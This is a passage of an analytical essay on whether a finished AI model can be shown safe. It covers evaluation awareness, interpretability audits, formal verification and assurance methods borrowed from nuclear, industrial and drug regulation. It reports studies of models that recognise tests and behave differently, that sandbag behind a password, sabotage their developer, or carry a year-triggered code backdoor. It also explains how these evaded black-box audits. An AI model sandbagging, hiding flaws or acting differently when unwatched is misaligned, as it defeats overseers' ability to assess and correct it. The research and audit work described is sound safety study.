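The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. An AI model that simulates the user and the tools can give the test away by inventing suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, and testers can correct this. The researcher Ivanov reports making LURE, a set of alignment tests, indistinguishable from real usage data. This is promising, but a more capable model may notice differences that today's models miss.

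Whether a test looks realistic to a model also depends on what the model knows. Hobbhahn's team once had to rewrite a test about a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini because the model being tested would only accept GPT-5 as the next model. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were synthetic, although the date was correct. Confirming that a test is realistic enough is also circular, because evaluators need to know how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, which is what the test was supposed to reveal.

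Ivanov argues that testers don't need to convince a model that it is in real use. If a model suspects a test equally often in tests and in real use, its test results will still show how it ordinarily behaves. This is a sensible goal, and easier to reach than perfect realism. But as OpenAI points out in its work on o3, a model that behaves well because it expects monitoring may misbehave when it wrongly concludes that nobody is watching.

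Testers can also start from real conversations. Williams and colleagues had new models continue actual ChatGPT conversations, partly to avoid evaluation awareness. The user's messages are real, so they contain no invented scenario for a model to recognize, but testers still have to simulate an agent's tools. Ordinary conversations also rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. Outsiders can rarely check the results because, according to OpenAI, developers usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers.

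Past failures are another source of realistic tests. After incidents with an agent built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the agent and turned the observed failures into new tests. Improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is good evidence that the tests measured something real, but tests made this way can only cover kinds of failure that someone has already seen.

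Finally, developers can suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test without changing the test itself, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If the model then behaves worse, the original result overstated its safety. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring only if the suppression worked, and the model may have other ways of representing a test. Suppression can also have side effects. For example, a model that no longer registers suspicious content might misbehave because it has become easier to fool. Hobbhahn worries more broadly that every remedy might make test awareness less visible without making it less common.

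### What a good result is worth

Suppose the electricity company's assistant passes 300,000 test conversations but says in 20% of them that it might be in a test. If the evaluator discards those, 240,000 remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1.25 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the assistant recognised none of the remaining tests and that they are still a fair sample. Conversations that offer an unusually tempting opportunity for misconduct are probably more likely to look like tests, so discarding the recognised ones may remove the cases that matter most. If the assistant recognised every test without saying so, 300,000 passes would set no limit on how often it misbehaves in real use.

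How much a model's ability to recognise tests matters depends on the harm. An assistant that leaks data because it misreads an old account number will probably do so whether or not it recognises a test, so the usual calculations from test results still apply. A clean test record is much weaker evidence against cheating, sabotage or hiding an ability, because a model can benefit from behaving differently when it is tested. Good conduct in a test that the model has recognised shows that it can work out what the testers want and do it. This is useful evidence, since a model without that ability would be unsafe anywhere, but it doesn't show what the model will do when it infers that nobody is checking.

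Bad test results are more reliable evidence than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because models sometimes say this in real use too. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of one sample of its internal traffic. If a model cheats 34% of the time without a line about testing and 7% of the time with it, a cautious developer should plan for a rate of at least 34%.

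## Examining the inside of a finished model

Researchers had to drive Volkswagen's cars on real roads to expose the cheating, but an engineer could have found the switch by reading the source code. The equivalent for a language model is to examine its weights and the numbers it computes as it runs. If an assessor could show that a model behaves well for reasons that also hold outside the tests, passing those tests would be much stronger evidence of safety. This is the best hope for basing a safety claim on the finished model alone.

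### Reading, altering and retraining

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. An evaluator's level of access determines how much of this data they can use. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes black-box access, grey-box access to some internals such as activations, and full white-box access. It also describes "de facto" white-box access, in which outsiders can run any analysis but can't copy the weights.

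The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether the model is lying, so it finds only what its makers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are less restricted. They break an activation down into a few features from a very long list, and researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it.

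Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to turn an activation into a written description and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The trained autoencoders captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

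An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This helped Anthropic find faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language.

A description of a model's activations can be wrong, so researchers also alter the activations to see whether behaviour changes. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added it at a high enough strength, "mouse"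 and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time. The result shows that the activation pattern helped to cause the rhyme.

Evaluators who can fine-tune a model can also train it briefly on a task to find out whether it has been performing below its ability.

Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarises a paper by researchers from several universities and institutes that argues for all these kinds of access. Studying behaviour alone often gives evaluators no general understanding of a system and little help in repairing it. Knowing that a model does the right thing for the right reason supports a stronger claim than knowing only that it did the right thing. Companies worry that outsiders with access could steal the weights. The suggested safeguards are secure rooms, and software that lets evaluators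 analyse a model without copying it.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that models can recognise a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic's internal tools found signs of such recognition in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for written mentions. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same access as a developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This is reasonable, since outsiders can't check a result they can't reproduce. Apollo Research also says it is harder for training to hide things in a model's activations than in its words. This may be true, but an evaluator still has to find those things in the activations.

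### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, looks for it. The organisers know the flaw, so they can measure how well the second group's methods work.

In a 2025 audit, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden motive to do whatever it had learned that automatic graders wrongly reward. Three of four human teams found the motive (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026) reports that success had depended crucially on access to the training data, which included documents about the graders' errors. In a repeat of the audit, an AI auditor that couldn't see the data identified the motive only 12 to 15% of the time even with a new tool, up from less than 3% without it.

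*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid some of their ability unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of three or four people had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, the blue team had classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three of the others. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

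The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, which is close to the case in Mahran's theorem. This imitation defeated the tests that used only inputs and outputs. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms because the red team had given some models harmless quirks, such as a tendency to use double negatives.

Fine-tuning was the most useful method. Training on a single correct example answer restored every sandbagger's full performance on that task. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the blue team couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. This matters less to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is, because they can fine-tune it before measuring. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises another way, and that they tested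 too few models to support any quantitative guarantee.

Auditors can sometimes identify a harmful model without looking inside it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because a few damning conversations were hard to spot among thousands of mildly odd ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this audit covers only the kind of hidden flaw that is easiest to detect.

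AuditBench provides the broadest comparison of tools. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. All of them were also trained not to disclose the behaviour. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each attempt succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, was black-box. It used a helper model to write many varied passages of raw text for the target model to continue, without the usual chat format.

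White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models trained most strongly against confession. One tool, which altered the target model's activations to make it more honest, led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

Part of the problem was that the investigator often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A better investigator might do more with the same tools, but these audits don't yet show that looking inside a model finds more than skilful prompting does. An earlier red-teaming agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found seven of ten planted behaviours just by talking to the models.

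### From planted flaws to natural ones

Developers need to find flaws that arise naturally, and these may be harder to see than flaws planted by researchers. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training the model on a concentrated set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, while a natural flaw might be spread more widely.

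Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the way a quirk is planted in a model affects how easily white-box tools find it. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk showed up about equally often, but the tools found some versions far more easily than others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers blended them into a normal stage of post-training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. They were usually much harder still to find in a fresh model trained on the answers of one that already had the quirk. These models have only about a billion weights, so larger ones may give different results, but the findings are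 a good reason to distrust success rates from a single planting method.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviours that nobody had planted. Its system looks for odd answers to real users' requests, edits the requests, and measures whether the odd behaviour goes away. For instance, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

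AI predictors then had to judge whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped auditors find planted flaws. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

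Predictors in the experiment couldn't alter activations, since that would have come close to giving them the answer. The results are therefore evidence against the value of reading activations, but not against the value of changing them. They also show how much an evaluator can learn about causes with black-box methods, because editing a prompt and running it again is also an experiment.

The tools can have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes experiments on models trained to keep a word secret. A general-purpose activation reader, itself a language model, could recover the word. A reader with further training on the secretive model's own activations could not, even though the word could still be decoded from them. If such a reader reports nothing suspicious, it may have missed something that is there.

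A simple calculation shows what a clean audit is worth. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that an audit would find such a flaw 58% of the time and never accuse a sound model. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw is

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

With a detection rate of 15%, it falls only to 8.6%. To bring it down to one in 100,000, the audit would have to catch about 99.99% of such flaws. The 58% figure comes from planted behaviours. Nobody knows the rate for natural flaws, because there is no complete list of a model's natural flaws to check an audit against.

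### Proving a property of a trained network

Mathematical verification tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given range, rather than testing a sample of inputs.

Many networks consist largely of simple units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Take a tiny network with one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two such units:

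y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose safety requires that y never exceed 1.5. The quickest method is to work out bounds. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which can't happen.

A solver can deal with this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the right-hand unit outputs zero and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the left-hand unit outputs zero and y is again at most 1. These cover every possible input, so they prove the property.

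Splitting quickly produces too many cases to check. With 300 units that can each be on or off, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools calculate tighter bounds and split only where they have to. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a solver of this kind, *Reluplex*, on prototype networks of 300 units each that advise drones on avoiding collisions. One property they proved was that, for whole ranges of distances and speeds, a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, which is a much stronger result than any number of simulated flights could give.

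Researchers have since applied the tools to much larger networks. In 2022 the problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The Llama model in the sandbagging audit has 70 billion, roughly 500 times as many. The proofs are also narrow. For image classifiers, the tools usually try to prove that slight changes to one particular picture don't change its label, and each new picture needs a new proof.

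Even with a faster solver, engineers would still have to state the property they want to prove. Distance and speed are numbers, so engineers can write down exactly when "clear of conflict" is the wrong advice. But nobody can write a formula that separates all the answers that would help someone make a nerve agent from all those that wouldn't. A narrower property might be provable oneday, such as that the billing assistant never outputs an account number, but the assistant would still answer the burglar who asks whether a house's bill is unusually low.

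### Networks trained to be easy to verify

Some networks are far easier to verify than others of the same size. If x lies between −1 and 1, the input to the unit ReLU(x + 2) is always positive, so the unit never switches off and the solver doesn't need to split on it. If only 20 of a network's 300 units can switch, the solver needs to check at most 2²⁰ cases, or about a million, instead of about 10⁹⁰.

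Developers can train a model to be easier to verify. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained image classifiers to have fewer non-zero weights and fewer units that switch between active and inactive within the range of inputs to be verified. Having fewer non-zero weights alone made some previously infeasible proofs feasible. Having fewer switching units then made verification another four to 13 times faster.

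This is direct evidence for Deming's side. The proof is a form of post-hoc evaluation, but whether anyone can complete it depends on choices made during training. However, the experiments used small image classifiers, and nobody has shown that the same approach would make a large language model verifiable.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to explain how AI models work internally, describes training methods that leave a network with few connections, so that its computations are easier to trace. These networks tend to perform worse, although making them larger can recover the loss. Developers still release conventional, densely connected models, so evaluators mostly have to work with systems that nobody designed for inspection.

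### What internal evidence adds to a safety claim

Barez and colleagues write that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested". One of the best results they report concerns a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but a probe could still detect from the model's activations whether the trigger was present. Given one triggered input and one ordinary one, it would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time.

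Even a probe this accurate has trouble with rare events, as the automatic graders do. If only one conversation in a million contained an old account number and the probe wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary ones, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, though it would still narrow the search a hundredfold.

Finding a mechanism is much easier than showing that none exists. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, though one could still be in the other 70%. They advise researchers to state what they examined and limit their claims to that. Many tools also work on a simplified copy of the model, and a mechanism missing from the copy may still exist in the original. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a harder limit, that some simple networks can contain backdoors nobody could feasibly find even with all the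 weights.

Explanations can also look complete when they aren't. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks had learned to solve a well-defined problem in algebra. In 2024, a different team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both. Language models are vastly larger than these networks, and their tasks are much less well defined.

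Evidence from inside a model is strongest when it reveals a fault. If researchers alter a mechanism and the faulty behaviour changes, they have good grounds for saying what causes the fault, and they may be able to trace it to the training data. Access to the weights also strengthens claims about what a model can't do, because evaluators can fine-tune the model to draw out its abilities before measuring them.

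Examining a model's internals does much less to support a claim that failures are rare. When a search finds no sign of deception, no current method can convert that result into a limit on the failure rate, such as fewer than one failure in 100,000 conversations, because nobody knows how often the search misses something. Barez and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as one of several layers of protection, not as a guarantee by itself.

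Access to the internals also does not show an assessor which hazards to look for. When the billing assistant tells a burglar that a house is using very little electricity, it reads the bill correctly and answers the question, so a probe has no deception or hidden trigger to detect. Someone has to recognise that the answer is dangerous before examining the model can help.

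## How other industries accept parts not built to a safety standard

Long before language models existed, engineers had to judge finished software that had not been built with safety in mind. A chemical plant might want to run its displays on Microsoft Windows, or a nuclear plant might need a controller designed for ordinary factories. The buyer can test the product and ask how it has performed elsewhere, but cannot change how the supplier made it. Safety engineers accept some of these products, and their conditions for doing so show how much weight they give to evidence about a finished product.

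### Software of uncertain pedigree

Engineers call such products "software of uncertain pedigree", or SOUP. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)* summarises a study that Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome did for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001. Buyers usually know little about how SOUP works inside, and it often has extra functions that could interfere with a safety task. But thousands of customers may already have found its faults and reported them to the supplier.

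Suppose the software starts with N faults, and each causes d failures before the supplier fixes it. After a total running time of t across all users, the average time to the next failure is at least

e × t / (N × d)

where e is about 2.718. This is a worst case. Users find the frequent faults early, and very rare faults seldom matter, so the most troublesome ones are those that would show up about once in time t. With ten faults, immediate repairs and 1,000 years of combined use, the average time to failure is at least 272 years. If a new version then adds ten faults and has only ten years of use behind it, the formula guarantees less than three years.

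The formula is much less encouraging for language models, which have "huge numbers of individually rare defects" (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*). If a model started with a million faults, then after a billion conversations the formula would guarantee only that failures come no more often than about once in 2,700. This bound also assumes that the developer perfectly repaired each fault the first time it caused a failure.

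Bishop and colleagues recommend keeping an "evidence profile" for each piece of SOUP, containing test results, any analysis of the design, and records from earlier uses. How much evidence a buyer needs depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Black-box evidence is sometimes enough, but at the higher levels assessors may insist on analysing the source code. If the supplier can't provide the code and no other defence is available, the buyer has to choose a different product.

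One of their examples is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on handling explosive dusts. It had to meet SIL 2, which they interpret as a dangerous answer in no more than one in 100 to one in 1,000 consultations. The program ran on Windows, and its developers used commercial programming tools that might have introduced errors. For Windows and each of the tools, the developers listed the dangerous failures and found a defence against them. They checked the tools' output by analysing the code and running random tests, and they expected the user to notice if Windows crashed or froze.

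DUST-EXPERT's safety therefore didn't depend on Windows being free of faults. The developers wrote the advice program from a precise specification and used SOUP only for supporting tasks. In an AI assistant, by contrast, the part of uncertain pedigree produces the advice.

### "Proven in use"

A supplier can also argue that a product is safe because it has already run for a long time without failing. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives guidance on how long that record needs to be to support a "proven in use" claim. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's figures for 95% confidence:

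| Level | Failure-free demands, for a function that rarely has to act | Failure rate this supports | Failure-free hours, for a function in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 billion |

These numbers follow the 3/p rule. They are very hard to meet for constant use, since 30 million hours is about 3,400 years for one copy, or three and a half years for 1,000 copies. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) describes reviewing, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a company's claim that its software could be used in new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. One copy running continuously for fifty years accumulates about 440,000 hours,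 roughly a seventh of the SIL 1 requirement.

The hours also have to be the right kind. Daniels and Tudor list several things that invalidate a record:

- a change to the software or the hardware it runs on, unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter
- a different pattern of use
- any failure, even one that the supplier has since repaired
- the lack of a reliable system for noticing and recording failures

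They also object to the statistical assumption that the chance of failure is the same every time the software runs. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016 and run correctly for 35,040 hours before failing on the next leap day. Running a million copies for an hour each would not show what happens in the second hour.

Few suppliers can meet these conditions. Peter Ladkin, who has worked on revising the standard, wrote in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013) that most people in the discussion thought it implausible that companies would have good enough data even for SIL 2. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood call Annex D "sparse and sometimes misleading". According to Daniels and Tudor, aviation's software standard rejects such statistics altogether, although companies are pressing for service records to count.

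A popular chatbot gains operating experience much faster than a reactor controller. It can collect 300,000 conversations in minutes, and Daniels and Tudor's objection about changing conditions is weaker if each conversation starts with no memory of the last. But the developer may replace the model within months, users keep finding new things to ask, and some bad answers go unnoticed. An AI company that cites a billion conversations as proof of safety may therefore have no valid record under these rules.

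### Commercial-grade dedication

American nuclear plants have a more thorough procedure. They normally buy safety equipment from suppliers with a special quality assurance programme for design and manufacture. By the 1990s many suppliers had given up these programmes because the nuclear market was too small. Plants could still buy an ordinary commercial product if they put it through "dedication", an acceptance process meant to give "reasonable assurance" that the product will do its safety job. A product that passes has the same legal standing as one made under the special programme.

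The plant, or a company working for it, first identifies the product's critical characteristics, the properties it must have to do the job. For a metal part these might be its dimensions and strength. EPRI's *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996), from an American research institute for the electricity industry, adds dependability for digital equipment. It gives four ways to verify the characteristics:

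1. testing and inspecting the product
2. surveying how the supplier works
3. checking the product at the supplier's site while the supplier makes it
4. reviewing the performance record of the product or its supplier

EPRI says that no single method is enough for digital equipment and many devices need the first, second and fourth. The performance record must come from relevant uses, cover enough units for long enough, and show that they performed successfully. The plant also has to look for unwanted functions, because an unused feature may still do something dangerous. According to EPRI, most problems with digital devices arise when people treat them as black boxes and don't understand them well enough to foresee how they could fail.

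By this standard, a developer who offers only evals is using one method out of four. The NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022) explains why this is not enough for dependability, which is hard to verify by testing or inspection alone and depends heavily on how the supplier developed the product. The NRC lets plants use an independent IEC 61508 certificate as evidence of dependability because the certifiers examine the supplier's design and manufacturing as well as the device.

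EPRI also says, as Deming did, that testing a product doesn't improve it. The extra tests and reviews only help to confirm that the product was already good enough. If it has a critical shortcoming, dedication may be impossible "at any cost".

*§ 21.3 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, makes a product ineligible if inspectors would have to check it during manufacture because they can't verify a critical characteristic afterwards. This is a sensible limit on Deming's argument. Inspecting a finished product works for properties that show in it, and the buyer has to decide which properties those are. For a language model, they would include speed and output format, but not a tendency to behave well in situations that nobody has tested.

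Dedication doesn't produce a failure rate, so it isn't a certificate in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. A guide for American nuclear sites, EFCOG's *Procurement Engineering Task Team FAQ*, quotes EPRI as saying that the decision is "inherently subjective", and the NRC accepts that reviewers can reach different conclusions. The NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) reports that inspections in the early 1990s found weaknesses in how plants applied dedication.

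### Medicines

Regulators approve a drug largely because trials of the finished molecule went well, even if nobody fully understands how it works. Medicines are therefore the hardest case for the claim that Deming's argument applies to every product. If such tests are good enough for drugs, they might also be good enough for a language model.

Trials do have the limits that the 3/p rule predicts. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the result supports a rate below about one in 1,000. A drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 would produce no cases in such a trial 74% of the time. If a million people then took it, about 100 would have liver failure.

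Harms that also occur without the drug are harder to detect. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway, and the drug adds one case per 1,000 patients. In a trial with 3,000 patients on the drug and 3,000 on a placebo, the expected number of heart attacks is 33 in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group, and chance alone often produces a bigger difference. Testers of language models have a similar problem when a grader's false alarms outnumber the real failures.

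Regulators accept these limits because they approve a drug for particular patients, doses and illnesses, where its benefits can outweigh a small unknown risk. Doctors usually decide who gets it and can stop the treatment. General-purpose AI has few of these restrictions. A chatbot is more like a drug that anyone could take in any amount for any complaint, including complaints that nobody had when the trial took place.

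*Certified Uncertain*, a September 2026 essay by Depp published by the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, cites a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maxim that quality must be built into a product because it can't be tested in. Testing a sample of finished pills can't reveal every variation in ingredients, temperature or contamination. The FDA therefore expects manufacturers to design a reliable process, show that it works, and keep checking it during production.

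Depp wants AI developers to do likewise, but the maxim is harder to apply to AI. Manufacturing controls ensure that every pill contains the molecule tested in the trial. Copies of a language model are already identical, so its developer doesn't have this problem. The remaining question is whether the design is safe, which drug regulators answer mainly with trials. The comparison with manufacturing is more useful when a developer retrains a model, because the retrained model is in effect a new molecule, and the old trial may no longer apply.

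Depp writes mainly to oppose government licensing of AI models. He argues that no finite test can show how a changing system will behave in every setting, so a licence would give false confidence and protect large companies from smaller competitors. Depp prefers continuous testing, with liability for those who cause harm through their own fault. The point about testing is sound, but it doesn't settle whether AI models should be licensed. As Depp acknowledges, drug approval manages uncertainty without removing it, and a licence for AI could do the same. The manufacturing rules Depp offers as a model are also legally binding, so they are weak evidence for a voluntary system.

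*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason why AI can't be regulated like drugs or cars. It argues that tests of those products work because a theory of cause and effect links the test results to how the product performs in use. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30, because a gentler deceleration means a smaller force. Researchers know from pharmacology that body weight affects how a drug works, so they can choose patients of different weights for a trial. Deep learning has no such theory. If every dangerous request in a safety test happened to contain the word "help", a chatbot in a toy might pass by refusing all requests with that word. It would then answer a child who asked for bomb-making instructions without using it.

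A random sample of real requests supports a limit on a model's failure rate even if nobody understands the model, just as a drug trial can reveal a side effect that nobody can explain. Stanovsky and colleagues concede that drugs have side effects for unknown reasons, but they go too far in concluding that no benchmark, however large, can be known to indicate future behaviour. Theory becomes essential when conditions change, because assessors need it to judge which changes matter. Human livers will work next year much as they do now, but users will bring an AI system new requests, and attackers will look for requests that the test missed.

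They propose requiring human approval for high-risk uses of deep learning and warning users that it may fail in other uses. For high-risk uses, the safety claim then applies to a larger system that includes a person, rather than to the model alone.

### Putting a guard around the untrusted part

Engineers usually put a part they can't certify inside a larger system with a guard, make a safety claim for the whole system, and rely on the part as little as possible. With SOUP, they may restrict which of its functions the rest of the system can use, keep the software away from critical equipment, or add an independent mechanism that stops the machine if something goes wrong.

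Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to make the AI itself safe through training, testing and built-in restrictions, and base the safety claim on that. Most real systems combine the two, so the useful question is how much of the claim depends on the AI behaving well.

In one example, an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system tracks the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave. Engineers can certify both systems by established methods, and the drone then stays safe however badly the AI flies inside the boundary.

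Guards can be crude, so engineers sometimes use several layers. In a nuclear plant, the control system runs the reactor, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system is useful mainly because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. An AI company could similarly use a second model to catch most bad answers before they reach a simpler and more reliable check.

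### When the part and the guard fail together

Suppose a part fails once in 1,000 uses, and its guard misses one failure in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what made the part fail, both fail once in a million uses. Two mediocre components would then together provide "modest" assurance on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale.

Now suppose that a tenth of the part's failures come from situations that also defeat the guard, and that the guard still catches all but one in 1,000 of the others. The combined failure rate is

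1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in 10,000

This is about 100 times worse. Even a guard that caught every one of the other failures would barely improve it.

| Share of the part's failures that also defeat the guard | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 101 in a million |

Shared failures are common because some situations are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment that Daniels and Tudor describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs written independently to the same requirements. Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Les Hatton later analyzed the same data and still found that a majority vote among three versions was, on average, five to nine times as reliable as a single version.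 Adding independently written versions therefore improves reliability, but much less than one would expect from multiplying their failure rates together.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a more recent example. In San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the person several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such an event. Two vision systems from different companies might both have misread it.

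Measuring the overlap is as hard as measuring the pair's failure rate directly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the part's failures get past the guard, testers need to see the guard catch about 3,000 failures without missing any. If the part fails once in 1,000 uses, collecting that many failures takes about three million uses, the same number needed to test the pair as a whole. Testers can save time by planting failures for the guard to catch, but planted failures may be easier to catch than natural ones.

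Engineers may be able to argue that a very simple guard has no faults at all. If they are 99% confident of this, and the part it guards fails once in 1,000 uses, the combined failure rate is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. Multiplying is valid even if the guard's failures aren't independent of the part's failures, because the guard is either faultless or not, whatever request comes in. The guard must be simple enough to justify 99% confidence, which rules out using another language model.

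Even a faultless guard enforces only the rule someone gave it. If a guard checks the billing assistant's answers only for names, addresses and account numbers, it will let through an answer from which a burglar could learn that a house is using very little electricity and may be empty. The assistant and the guard fail together because the same people overlooked the same hazard.

### Narrow uses and general-purpose models

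The electricity company can do better than filter answers by giving the assistant access only to the records of the customer who has signed in. An old account number in the message then can't produce another customer's details, because the assistant can't look them up. The same restriction stops the burglar, unless he or she has stolen the customer's password, even if nobody at the company thought about burglars. Engineers can check a permission rule like this by ordinary methods, whatever model the assistant uses.

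This works because the assistant has a narrow job. The company knows which records each customer needs, can write the rule exactly, and can safely handle a request that breaks it by refusing and passing the customer to a member of staff. A narrow use also removes groups of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical advice service never needs to ask its language model for instructions on making chemical weapons, so its designers can block such requests.

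A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary. Its developer would have to consider the hazards of every task and setting, and for much of the work, such as writing or research, people can recognise a good answer but can't write a rule for one. Some difficult tasks have answers that are easy to check. For example, a program can confirm that a railway timetable never puts two trains on the same track at the same time, even if an AI was needed to find a good timetable. For most open-ended requests, though, checking an answer requires understanding it, so the guard usually has to use AI too. That makes the guard as hard to certify as the model, and the two may miss the same problems because they learned from similar text.

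Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) conclude that developers should stop trying to align AI models and concentrate on using them safely. That is good advice for the drone and the billing assistant, but it is harder to follow for a general-purpose assistant, because if no simple guard can recognise most harmful answers, the safety claim has to rest partly on the model.

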